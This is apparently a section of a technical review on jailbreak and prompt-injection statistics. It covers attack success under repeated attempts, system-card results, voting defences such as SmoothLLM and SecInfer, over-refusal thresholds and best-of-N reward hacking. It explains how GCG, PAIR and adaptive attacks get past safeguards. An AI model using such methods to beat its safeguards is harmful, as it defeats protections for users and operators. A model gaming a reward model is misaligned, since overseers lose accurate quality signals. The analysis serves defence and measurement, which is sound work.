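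In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that published attack success rates are inflated, partly because judges' verdicts are random too. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge classified the result as harmful in all $k$ repeated evaluations. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the judge's randomness caused it.

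I think this shows that judge settings can change the reported numbers a lot, but it doesn't show that the true rates are 12 to 24 points lower.

The stricter rule also discards real successes. If a judge recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time, the response has only a 60% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row. Some comparisons used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the result by ten percentage points.

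### How exponentials add up to a power law

If a model has probability $p$ of complying with a request on each try, the chance that it refuses $N$ times in a row is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. The power law for a whole set of requests falls much more slowly because $p$ differs between requests. Hughes and colleagues found that which requests were harder to get a model to comply with was similar across most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

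Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of four kinds of request, with success probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. The average is 2.8%. The table compares this set with one in which every request has the average probability:

| Attempts per request | ASR@N, mixed requests | ASR@N, identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 68% | nearly 100% |
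| 10,000 | 91% | nearly 100% |

In the mixed set, early attempts break the easy requests and leave the hard ones, so progress slows. After $N$ attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$, so the long-run curve depends on how many requests have a very small $p$. If the share of requests with $p$ below a small $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^\alpha$, the share still unbroken after $N$ attempts falls roughly as the power law $N^{-\alpha}$.

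### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this argument into a forecasting method. They assume that the values of $p$ across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

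The beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more the requests bunch up near $p=0$. To get the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts, we average $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

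The integral is easy because multiplying by $(1-p)^N$ just replaces $\beta$ with $\beta+N$. The last step rewrites the beta functions in terms of the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$, the final ratio is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\alpha},\qquad C=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}$$

When the success rate is close to 1, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)$ is almost the same as $1-\mathrm{ASR@}N$, so this agrees with the law that Hughes and colleagues had found by fitting curves. Comparing the formula at a small number of attempts $n$ and a large number $N$ also removes the constant $C$:

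$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, Feng and colleagues use $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$ in a simulation. With these values, requests have on average a 9.1% chance of breaking on each attempt, and 26.4% of them are still unbroken after 100 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by $10^{-0.4}$, or about 0.40, which leaves 10.5%. The forecast for ASR@1000 is therefore 89.5%, and the exact formula gives 89.4%.

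The researchers tested the method on the same 159 requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. In one case they predicted 74.28%, and the measured rate was 75.16%. The average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and results table, though its introduction gives 1.25. The worst forecast was about six points too low.

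A simpler method uses each request's observed success rate as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^N$. Its average error was 12.04 points. If a request never succeeds in 100 attempts, this method predicts that it never will, although a request with a true success rate as high as 3% would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time.

The same differences between requests also explain why an attack that succeeds more often on the first attempt can fall behind after repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random surface variations succeeded less often on the first attempt than a method called ADV-LLM. They had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts they led by 93% to 75% under the same judge. This can happen, for example, if attack A has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the requests and never works on the rest, while attack B has a 5% chance per attempt on all of them. A leads by 10% to 5% on the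 first attempt, but B leads by 54% to 48% after 15 attempts because A can never exceed 50%.

In the Beta model, the success rate on a single attempt is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, but $\alpha$ alone determines how quickly the unbroken share shrinks over many attempts. The larger $\alpha$ is, the faster it shrinks. One passage in the paper states the opposite, which contradicts the paper's own formula.

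The model also implies that every request will succeed if it is repeated enough times, because it assigns no probability to $p=0$. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which a share $\pi$ of requests can never succeed, so the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$. It is hard to choose between the two versions because no realistic test can distinguish a request that never succeeds from one with a one-in-a-million chance.

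Requests can also break faster than the power law predicts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that a pure power law requires some requests to be almost perfectly safe. If even the safest request has a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt, the share still unbroken after $N$ attempts shrinks at least as fast as $0.99^N$. In the paper's experiments, small models followed a power law without an attack, but Llama 3.2 3B broke much faster than that under a strong attack. A stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law even when attacked. A forecast based on a weak attack could therefore badly underestimate the success of a stronger one.

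### What system cards report

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Most of the results for repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Prompt injection differs from a user asking for something harmful, but the same statistics apply because the attacker can also try many times.

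Older results also show success rising more slowly than it would if every case were equally vulnerable. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%.

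Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports attack success rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because classifiers redirected 23% of Fable 5.1's test runs to an older Claude model, and the other companies' public services may have had different safeguards.

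Figures from different cards are even harder to compare. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, but the later Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for the same model, on a larger set of scenarios and attacks.

The Opus 5 card also shows clearly how much $p$ can vary. In tests where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended reasoning on, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, and all the successes came from one scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, that rate would have produced at least one success in about nine scenarios.

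A safeguard can also block most attempts and still leave nearly every scenario open to a persistent attacker. For coding tasks, the Fable 5.1 card reports that a stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts and at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. Adding detectors for injected instructions cut the success rate per attempt to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Without the detectors, every success was against the older model that handled redirected requests, not Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic considers the test unusually favourable to the attacker, who had trained on the same scenarios, and notes that real attackers risk detection when they try repeatedly.

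Other developers publish less of this information. VentureBeat's 2026 comparison of safety documents found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for prompt injection, and that Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models. The OpenAI results over several attempts mentioned earlier are for jailbreaks.

For ordinary harmful requests, even Anthropic's cards mostly give averages. In one test of the model behind Fable 5.1, the company sent 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, without its additional safeguards, and reports a refusal rate of 90.3%. About 59 of the 610 responses were therefore not refusals. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals at least once could be anywhere from about 10%, if those responses all came from a few requests, to 97%, if they were spread as widely as possible. Anthropic already has the data to narrow this down, and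 would only need to report how many of the 61 requests succeeded at least once.

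## Does majority voting protect refusals?

In theory, voting strengthens refusals whenever the model refuses more than half the time. To count votes, however, an operator must first decide which responses to treat as the same. Two refusals rarely have exactly the same wording, which is why Yang and colleagues considered voting ill-defined for safety tasks. Most voting defences solve this with a judge, a program that labels each response as a refusal or compliance.

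### Why the vote needs a judge

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) compared voting with and without a judge model. A simulated company assistant answered questions from saved notes, one of which stated a false policy planted by an attacker. For each question, the assistant wrote five responses, each based on a different random selection of five notes. The system then chose either the most common exact wording or the judge model's most common verdict.

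The false policy won in 14 of 15 scenarios when the system counted wordings, but in only two when it counted verdicts on the same sets of responses. Responses based on the planted note repeated one specific claim, such as a spending limit, while the other responses were all phrased differently, so two identical false responses could beat three safe ones. The result of two in 15 was partly luck, since the false policy won 37.8% of the votes on verdicts across 450 trials. Sharma did not repeat the vote on wordings at that scale.

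The simplest judge is a list of phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 typical refusal phrases and counts almost any response without them as a successful jailbreak. This method is free and instant, but it can count a response that apologizes and then complies as a refusal, and miss refusals with unusual wording. A language model is usually more accurate. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a model judge and a person agreed on 90 of 100 responses. The model labeled eight responses as refusals that the person labeled as answers, and did the reverse for two.

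The dangerous mistake for a voting defence is labelling a harmful response as a refusal. Suppose 30% of samples are harmful, the rest are refusals, and the judge labels a tenth of the harmful ones as refusals. The refusal group then contains the 70% of samples that are real refusals and another 3% that are harmful. If refusals win and the system returns a random response from that group, the user gets a harmful response about 4% of the time, no matter how many samples it draws. The operator can avoid this by returning a fixed refusal message instead.

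Judge models also sometimes refuse to judge. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), the judge declined to score 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge labelled 167 of those 240 as successful attacks, so treating a missing verdict as a refusal would have been wrong for most of them.

### Altering the prompt before the vote

An operator can sample several responses to the same prompt and take a vote. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a version in which ties count as refusals. It takes three to five times the computation of a single response and, as the paper acknowledges, fails when every sample is unsafe. A strong jailbreak can make every sample unsafe, so other defences alter the prompt first. Later defences of this kind followed SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023. It randomly changes characters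 in several copies of the prompt, has a judge label the response to each copy, and returns a response with the majority label.

The alterations were meant to counter attacks such as GCG, which uses a computer search to find a string of near-gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of the characters in these strings could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

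The mathematical guarantee for this defence assumes that an attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the attack string change, and the value of $k$ determines whether voting helps. Suppose a 100-character prompt ends with a 50-character attack string, and the defence changes ten random characters in each copy of the prompt. If $k$ is five, the attack fails in 63% of copies, and a majority vote raises the chance of stopping it above 63%. If $k$ is six, the attack fails in only 37% of copies, and voting lowers the chance of stopping it below that.

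Jailbreaks written in ordinary prose are harder to break this way. In an attack called PAIR, for example, one language model writes persuasive prompts for another and refines them after each failure. AutoDAN-Turbo also uses a language model and combines several jailbreak strategies. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* tries to stop such attacks by adding a repair step. After changing characters or words in each copy, the defence rewrites it in normal language, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or summarizing it. In the strongest version, a small neural network chooses the type of rewriting for each prompt.

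The table shows attack success rates for two older models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, and their accuracy on harmless instructions:

| Test | No defence | SmoothLLM | Disrupt-and-rectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 95.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | 98% | 52% | 20% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo | 80% | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 56% | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5, AutoDAN-Turbo | 64% | 56% | 31% |
| Vicuna, accuracy | 38.1% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
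| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 63.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% |

SmoothLLM cut Vicuna's accuracy nearly in half, and the newer defence avoided most of that loss. Accuracy here measures whether responses follow instructions such as writing only in lowercase letters, so a model can lose points because it refused or because the alterations garbled the instruction.

The newer defence also differs when compliance wins the vote, because it returns the model's response to the original question rather than to an altered copy. This helps preserve quality, but no judge checks the final response. In practice, the operator has only the user's full prompt, so if compliance wins the vote on a jailbreak, the system would send that jailbreak to the model unaltered.

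### What the guarantee assumes

The paper's guarantee starts from the condition given earlier, that the chance $\alpha$ of a refusal on a single altered copy must be far enough above one half. With ten copies and a target of 95% reliability, this means about 89%. To work out how much of the prompt to alter, the paper assumes that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to $q$, the share of the text altered:

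$$\alpha(q)\ge\alpha(0)+Lq$$

If the unaltered jailbreak always works, then $\alpha(0)=0$, and altering the following share of the text is enough for reliability $1-\epsilon$ with $N$ copies:

$$q\ge\frac{1}{2L}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac2N\ln\frac1\epsilon}\right)$$

For instance, if altering each extra 1% of the text makes a refusal at least ten percentage points more likely, then $L=10$ and the defence has to alter about 9% of the text. The guarantee needs $\alpha$ to rise at some minimum rate. The paper calls $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so the minimum rate is a separate assumption about the attack. For a jailbreak that survives rewording, $L$ could be close to zero, which would make the guarantee useless.

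The experiments also suggest that the alterations matter more than the number of votes, since altering more of the text lowered attack success more than adding copies did. The better type of alteration depended on the attack. In tests on Vicuna with ten copies and 10% of the text altered, GCG succeeded 3–10% of the time when characters were changed and 17–26% when words were changed. Changing words worked better against PAIR, but PAIR still succeeded at least half the time.

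Ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single response. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and kept GCG's success rate at 1% or less. Ties count as refusals, however, so either of the two copies can block a request by refusing it. The paper reports only attack success for two copies, not the effect on harmless requests.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can also look strong because the attacker has not adapted to it. When PAIR attacked the defended Vicuna directly, its success rate rose from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM and from 20% to 22% against the newer defence. PAIR was the only adaptive attack in that test.

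Alotaibi and Ahmed used a more demanding attack, which searched for combinations of ordinary sentences to put before a harmful request and tested them on the defended system during the search. SmoothLLM with four copies lowered this attack's success rate on Vicuna only from 74% to 65%. The same defence had lowered the success rate of a fixed gibberish suffix from 32% to 5%.

A separate classifier that checked prompts and responses did far better, cutting the success rate of the sentence-based attack to 3%. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, still got past the classifier 19% of the time.

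### Voting against injected instructions

In *SecInfer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested voting against prompt injection. They gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks such as classifying news articles, and hid instructions for a different task in the text it had to read. Without a defence, an attack that combined several hand-written tricks succeeded 54–87% of the time across six sets of tasks. Majority voting over five samples lowered this to 34–45%, and best-of-N selection lowered it to 6–21%.

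Majority voting did poorly because the hidden instruction affects every sample and can make most of them follow the attacker.

The researchers' own method, SecInfer, reduced this attack's success rate to zero on all six sets. For each of the five samples, it picks a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) at random from a varied set, to encourage the model to approach the task in different ways. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, SecInfer discards any response that isn't on the list and takes a vote among the rest. For open-ended tasks, it groups similar responses and has a judge model choose the one that best fits the original task. One good response can therefore be selected even if the other four are bad.

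This suggests that most of the protection comes from checking responses against the user's task, not from counting votes. That check failed when the user and the attacker both wanted the model to classify the sentiment of a review, because the attacker's answer was on the list too. In that case, SecInfer lowered the attack's success rate only from 90% to 79%.

None of the six attacks designed to defeat SecInfer succeeded more than 6% of the time, though some kept the model from completing the user's task. On AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that use tools, SecInfer reduced attack success from 21% to 2%. It took about 0.61 seconds per task, compared with 0.09 seconds without a defence.

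### Voting on questions about safety

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a different kind of test, with multiple-choice questions about safety and the law in mainland China and Hong Kong, on subjects such as domestic violence, privacy and consumer rights. Cao, Zhu and colleagues tested 20 models, sampling five answers to each question and taking the most common. Eighteen of the models scored higher with voting than with a single answer. GPT-4o gained 0.8 percentage points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.4.

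These results fit the theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the most consistent answers, hardly changed, because voting has no effect when all the samples agree. Vicuna-13B, which answered only about 30% of questions correctly, lost 0.6 points.

However, the test measures whether models can identify the safe or lawful answer, not whether they refuse harmful requests. A model could identify something as illegal and still help with it. The scoring also treats a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, so a vote that replaced refusals with correct answers would raise a model's score. These results are evidence that voting improves safety knowledge, but they provide very little evidence about jailbreaks.

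### When most samples are wrong

Sharma's experiment is a good test of the one-half threshold because it is possible to calculate how often a sample includes a planted note. In the table, the worst case assumes that every response based on a planted note repeats the false claim:

| Planted notes in the pool | Samples that include one | Worst case after five votes | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
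| 1 of 20 | 25% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 1 of 11 | 45% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 of 12 | 68% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 of 13 | 80% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The measured results are close to the worst case, which is what the binomial formula predicts if nearly every affected sample repeats the false claim. Voting helped when fewer than half of the samples included a planted note. With two or three planted notes, the false claim won the vote more often than it could have appeared in a single sample.

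More samples from the same model can't solve this problem, but using different models might, if they fail on different requests. Yang and colleagues found some support for this, though in debates, where models read each other's responses, rather than in votes between independent samples. Groups of models from different families usually ended up about as safe as their safest member, while copies of one model often became less safe.

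Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested actual votes in a related setting, using hidden instructions to manipulate models that were grading other models' responses. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B, but only 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Gemma had just one of the seven votes, so much of the improvement may come from the other models being harder to fool. Comparing the committee with its most robust member would show how much voting itself contributed. Attacks also transferred between open models at rates of up to 62.6%, so the members of a committee of such models are far from independent.

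Even very different safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately, including text filters, classifiers and a voting defence. The choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Without the classifier that blocked almost everything, the average correlation between two safeguards' failures was 0.59. It fell to 0.17 after the researchers accounted for how easily each request got past the undefended model. Some requests get past a model more easily than others, and adding voters doesn't change that.

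### Repeating the whole vote

An attacker can also send a request to the voting system repeatedly, as in the earlier example of twenty variants. At $p=0.3$, ten independent tries have an 83% chance of at least one success when the system takes five votes per request. With 25 votes, the chance falls to 16%, but the operator has to generate 250 samples for the ten tries. Even with 25 votes, an attacker who keeps going has a 95% chance of at least one success after about 170 requests.

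A value of 0.3 is realistic for some attacks, since text prompts that succeeded in the repeated-attempt experiments worked again about 30% of the time. At this value, voting filters out many of the harmful responses that an attacker would otherwise get by luck.

Majority voting gives much less protection if the attacker can find a wording that works more than half the time. For example, an attacker might have 100 wordings, of which 99 work 5% of the time and one works 60% of the time. With 25 votes, an attacker who tries each wording once has about an 85% chance of getting a harmful response, almost all of it from the strongest wording. If all 100 wordings instead worked about 5.6% of the time, which is the same average, the attacker would have practically no chance.

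### Stricter thresholds and over-refusal

An operator can choose a threshold other than one half. SmoothLLM lets the operator set the share of responses that must be harmful before the system returns a harmful one, and raising that share makes the defence stricter. With a judge that separates compliance from refusal, the operator can similarly require more samples to comply before the system answers.

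The table compares three requests under different rules. A single sample complies 30% of the time for the harmful request, 90% for the ordinary harmless one, and 60% for a harmless one that looks suspicious, like the earlier question about bleach:

| Samples that must comply | Harmful request answered | Ordinary request refused | Suspicious-looking request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
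| 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.9% | 32% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 66% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.24% | 41% | 92% |

An ordinary majority vote improves all three results over a single sample. If four samples must comply, the system is much safer but refuses two thirds of the suspicious-looking requests. An ordinary majority vote can also increase over-refusal. If a model answers a harmless question only 40% of the time, a majority vote over five samples raises the refusal rate from 60% to 68%.

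Taking more samples helps separate requests that the model already treats differently. If at least 16 of 25 samples must comply before the system answers, it answers the harmful request less than 0.1% of the time and refuses the ordinary one less than 0.1% of the time. However, it still refuses the suspicious-looking request 58% of the time. No threshold can separate a harmless request from a harmful one if the model is equally likely to comply with both, because the vote depends only on how often the model complies.

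Whether voting reduces needless refusals also depends on the judge's labels. SmoothLLM's judge checks whether a response is harmful, so it groups needless refusals with helpful answers. If the system picks a random response from that group, a model that refuses a harmless request 10% of the time will still refuse it 10% of the time after the vote.

The strictest rule lets any single objection block a response. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with their seven safeguards together, the system refused 83% of harmless prompts, higher than the 60% estimated from testing each safeguard separately.

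## When does choosing the highest-scored response lead to reward hacking?

Best-of-N selection can return a good response that appears in only one sample in ten, which majority voting rarely does, because a single high score is enough. But the reward model can also give a bad response a high score by mistake, and every extra sample is another chance for that to happen.

### Why the winning score is too high

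The proxy reward of a response is its true reward plus an error. Suppose that true rewards and errors are independent, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest proxy reward out of 16 then has an average proxy reward of 2.5 but an average true reward of only 1.25. Errors average zero across all responses, but the selected response has an average error of 1.25 because responses with positive errors are more likely to be selected.

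In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

An inflated score does not by itself mean that selection has done harm. In this example, the average true reward keeps rising with N and reaches 2.3 with 1,000 samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If $r$ is the true reward and $e$ is an independent error, both normal with mean zero, a response with score $s$ has an expected true reward of

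$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r+e=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,s$$

When scoring errors have the same variance as quality, half of any increase in the score reflects better quality, and when their variance is four times as large, a fifth does. Higher-scored responses are still better on average in both cases, so ordinary noise in the scores can't explain why the true reward sometimes falls.

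### Measuring how hard a system selects

Researchers usually plot results against KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the responses from the model's own distribution. To calculate it, we give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's samples that score below it. The rank of a single random sample is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of N samples has the density $Nu^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ samples must all rank below it. The divergence is therefore

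$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for four samples, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000. Beyond the first few samples, each doubling of N adds a little under 0.7 nats.

The formula is exact if two samples never tie, which is nearly true of long responses because they are rarely identical. If ties can occur, the formula gives only an upper bound, which may be loose. For example, suppose a model can give only two responses, a refusal 70% of the time and a harmful text 30% of the time, and the reward model prefers the refusal. The best of five samples is then a refusal 99.8% of the time, and the true divergence is 0.34 nats, while the formula gives 0.81. However many samples are drawn, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/0.7)$, or 0.36 nats.

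### The founding experiment

Human ratings were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked how the gold model scored them.

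The gold reward first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and zero is the average reward of a single sample, the results fit the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon losses offset that rise. The researchers chose this form using results for up to 1,000 samples. The formula still fitted when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, so the agreement is a successful prediction and not just the result of a flexible curve.

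The slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$. It reaches zero at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the reward peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For example, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$ put the peak at $d=1.67$, which is a divergence of 2.78 nats, or about 43 samples:

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 |
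| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.16 |

Sixteen samples achieve 97% of the best possible gain, so an operator who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by stopping early. The table also shows that overoptimized selection can still be better than none. With 1,000 samples, the true reward is well past its peak but still higher than with four, and it falls back to the level of a single sample only at about 180,000. The proxy score rises throughout, so an operator cannot detect the decline from it.

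Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more selection. The amount of training data also mattered, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Using a better model to write the responses did not make overoptimization worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gain from selection was smaller, but the peak came at almost the same divergence.

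The same study also trained models against the proxies with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to raise its score. Training required a much larger KL divergence than selection for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a fair way to compare selection pressure only within one method.

These numbers may not apply to safety. The gold model measured the general quality of responses, not whether they were harmful. It was also a reward model with the same kind of architecture as the proxies, so the experiment could not detect errors they shared. If both overrated flattery, for instance, the experiment would have recorded more flattery as an improvement.

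### How much training data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they did not find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

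The two terms in this formula are separate limits. The limit from $K$ is familiar from statistics. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of N samples averages about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, even with a perfect reward model. $K$ is close to $\log N$, and the exact bound in the paper is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The number of comparisons, $M$, limits the gain because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and, in the paper's simplified model, carry no information about any others. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to the current prompt, the selector effectively chooses among at most $2pM$ candidates on average, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Once the gain reaches this limit, extra samples can't help unless the developer also collects more comparisons.

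In theory, then, the right number of samples depends on the size of the training set. The upper bound suggests letting N grow in proportion to $M$, while the procedure the paper proves to work needs N to grow only with the square root of $M$. An operator can't calculate N from either result, because nobody knows $p$ for a real system.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

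However, a curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the researchers' own test could not distinguish the two curves for that proxy. With noisy labels, plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The evidence that more data brings slowly diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. The researchers also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

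In its pure form, the law means that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25%. It revises the earlier work by linking the height of the peak to the amount of data, but it doesn't replace the falling part of the earlier curve. The theory assumes an ideal reward model, whose scores equal the expected true reward given the data. Choosing the highest-scored response then can't lower the expected true reward, because responses with higher scores are better on average. The decline in experiments must therefore come from reward models that fail to lower their scores when there is little evidence.

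### When decline is inevitable

Iyengar showed that only the very highest-scored responses matter when N is large. The expected true reward therefore approaches the average true reward of those responses. If a smaller N has already given an expected true reward above that average, the expected true reward must eventually fall as N increases.

Whether this happens can depend on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how often extreme errors occur. Suppose again that true rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and that errors are unrelated to them. If the errors are also normal, the true reward of high-scoring responses rises without limit as their scores increase. If the chance of an error greater than $x$ is $e^{-x}$, which is a heavier tail, their true reward levels off at one standard deviation above average.

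Now suppose the chance of an error greater than $x$ is $1/x^2$, for $x$ above 1. In 10,000 samples, the largest error is typically around 100, while the highest true reward is around 4. The highest-scored sample is therefore almost always the one with the largest error. Since errors are unrelated to quality, its expected true reward is close to that of a random sample. Choosing the highest-scored response improves true reward when there are few samples, but the gain disappears when there are enough of them.

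A decline in true quality is inevitable when scoring errors have heavier tails than true rewards and those tails are also heavier than exponential. If true quality has the heavier tail, selection mostly picks good responses, because a very high score is more likely to come from a rare, excellent response than from a rare, enormous error.

If the reward model's errors are independent of response quality, they can cancel the gain from choosing the highest-scored response, but they can't make the result worse than a random sample. The result can be worse only if the reward model overrates bad responses the most. Gao and colleagues think that most of the decline they saw came from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer responses were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer responses well past the length that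 helps.

The reward model in our earlier example, which wrongly gave high scores to 10% of harmful responses, has this kind of flaw. Its errors matter because they put harmful responses at the top of the ranking, regardless of how large the errors are.

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns as selection increases: the true reward can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They present a theorem that it can change direction at most once. As stated, the theorem is too strong, because it allows the true reward to vary with the score in any way at all. Imagine a reward model for which responses are correct only if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-N selection returns a correct response is

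$$0.9^N-0.5^N+1-0.999^N$$

This is 40% for one sample, 61% for three, 7% for 30 and 63% for 1,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the average true reward rises with the score and then falls, without rising again at the highest scores. That is probably the common case, but an operator should check it before relying on it.

### The coverage argument

Other theorists study coverage, which is how likely the model is to produce a good response. If good responses are rare, finding one requires a large N, but a large N weakens any guarantee about the reward model.

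Suppose we know the root-mean-square size of the reward model's errors on ordinary samples. Best-of-N selection gives a response of rank $u$ a weight of $Nu^{N-1}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the selected response satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}\,|e|\;\le\;\frac{N}{\sqrt{2N-1}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}$$

The multiplier is 2.9 for 16 samples and 22 for 1,000, so a reward model that is accurate on ordinary responses could be very inaccurate on the ones it selects. But these multipliers are worst cases. In the example with normal errors, the average error on the best of 1,000 samples is only about 2.3 standard deviations.

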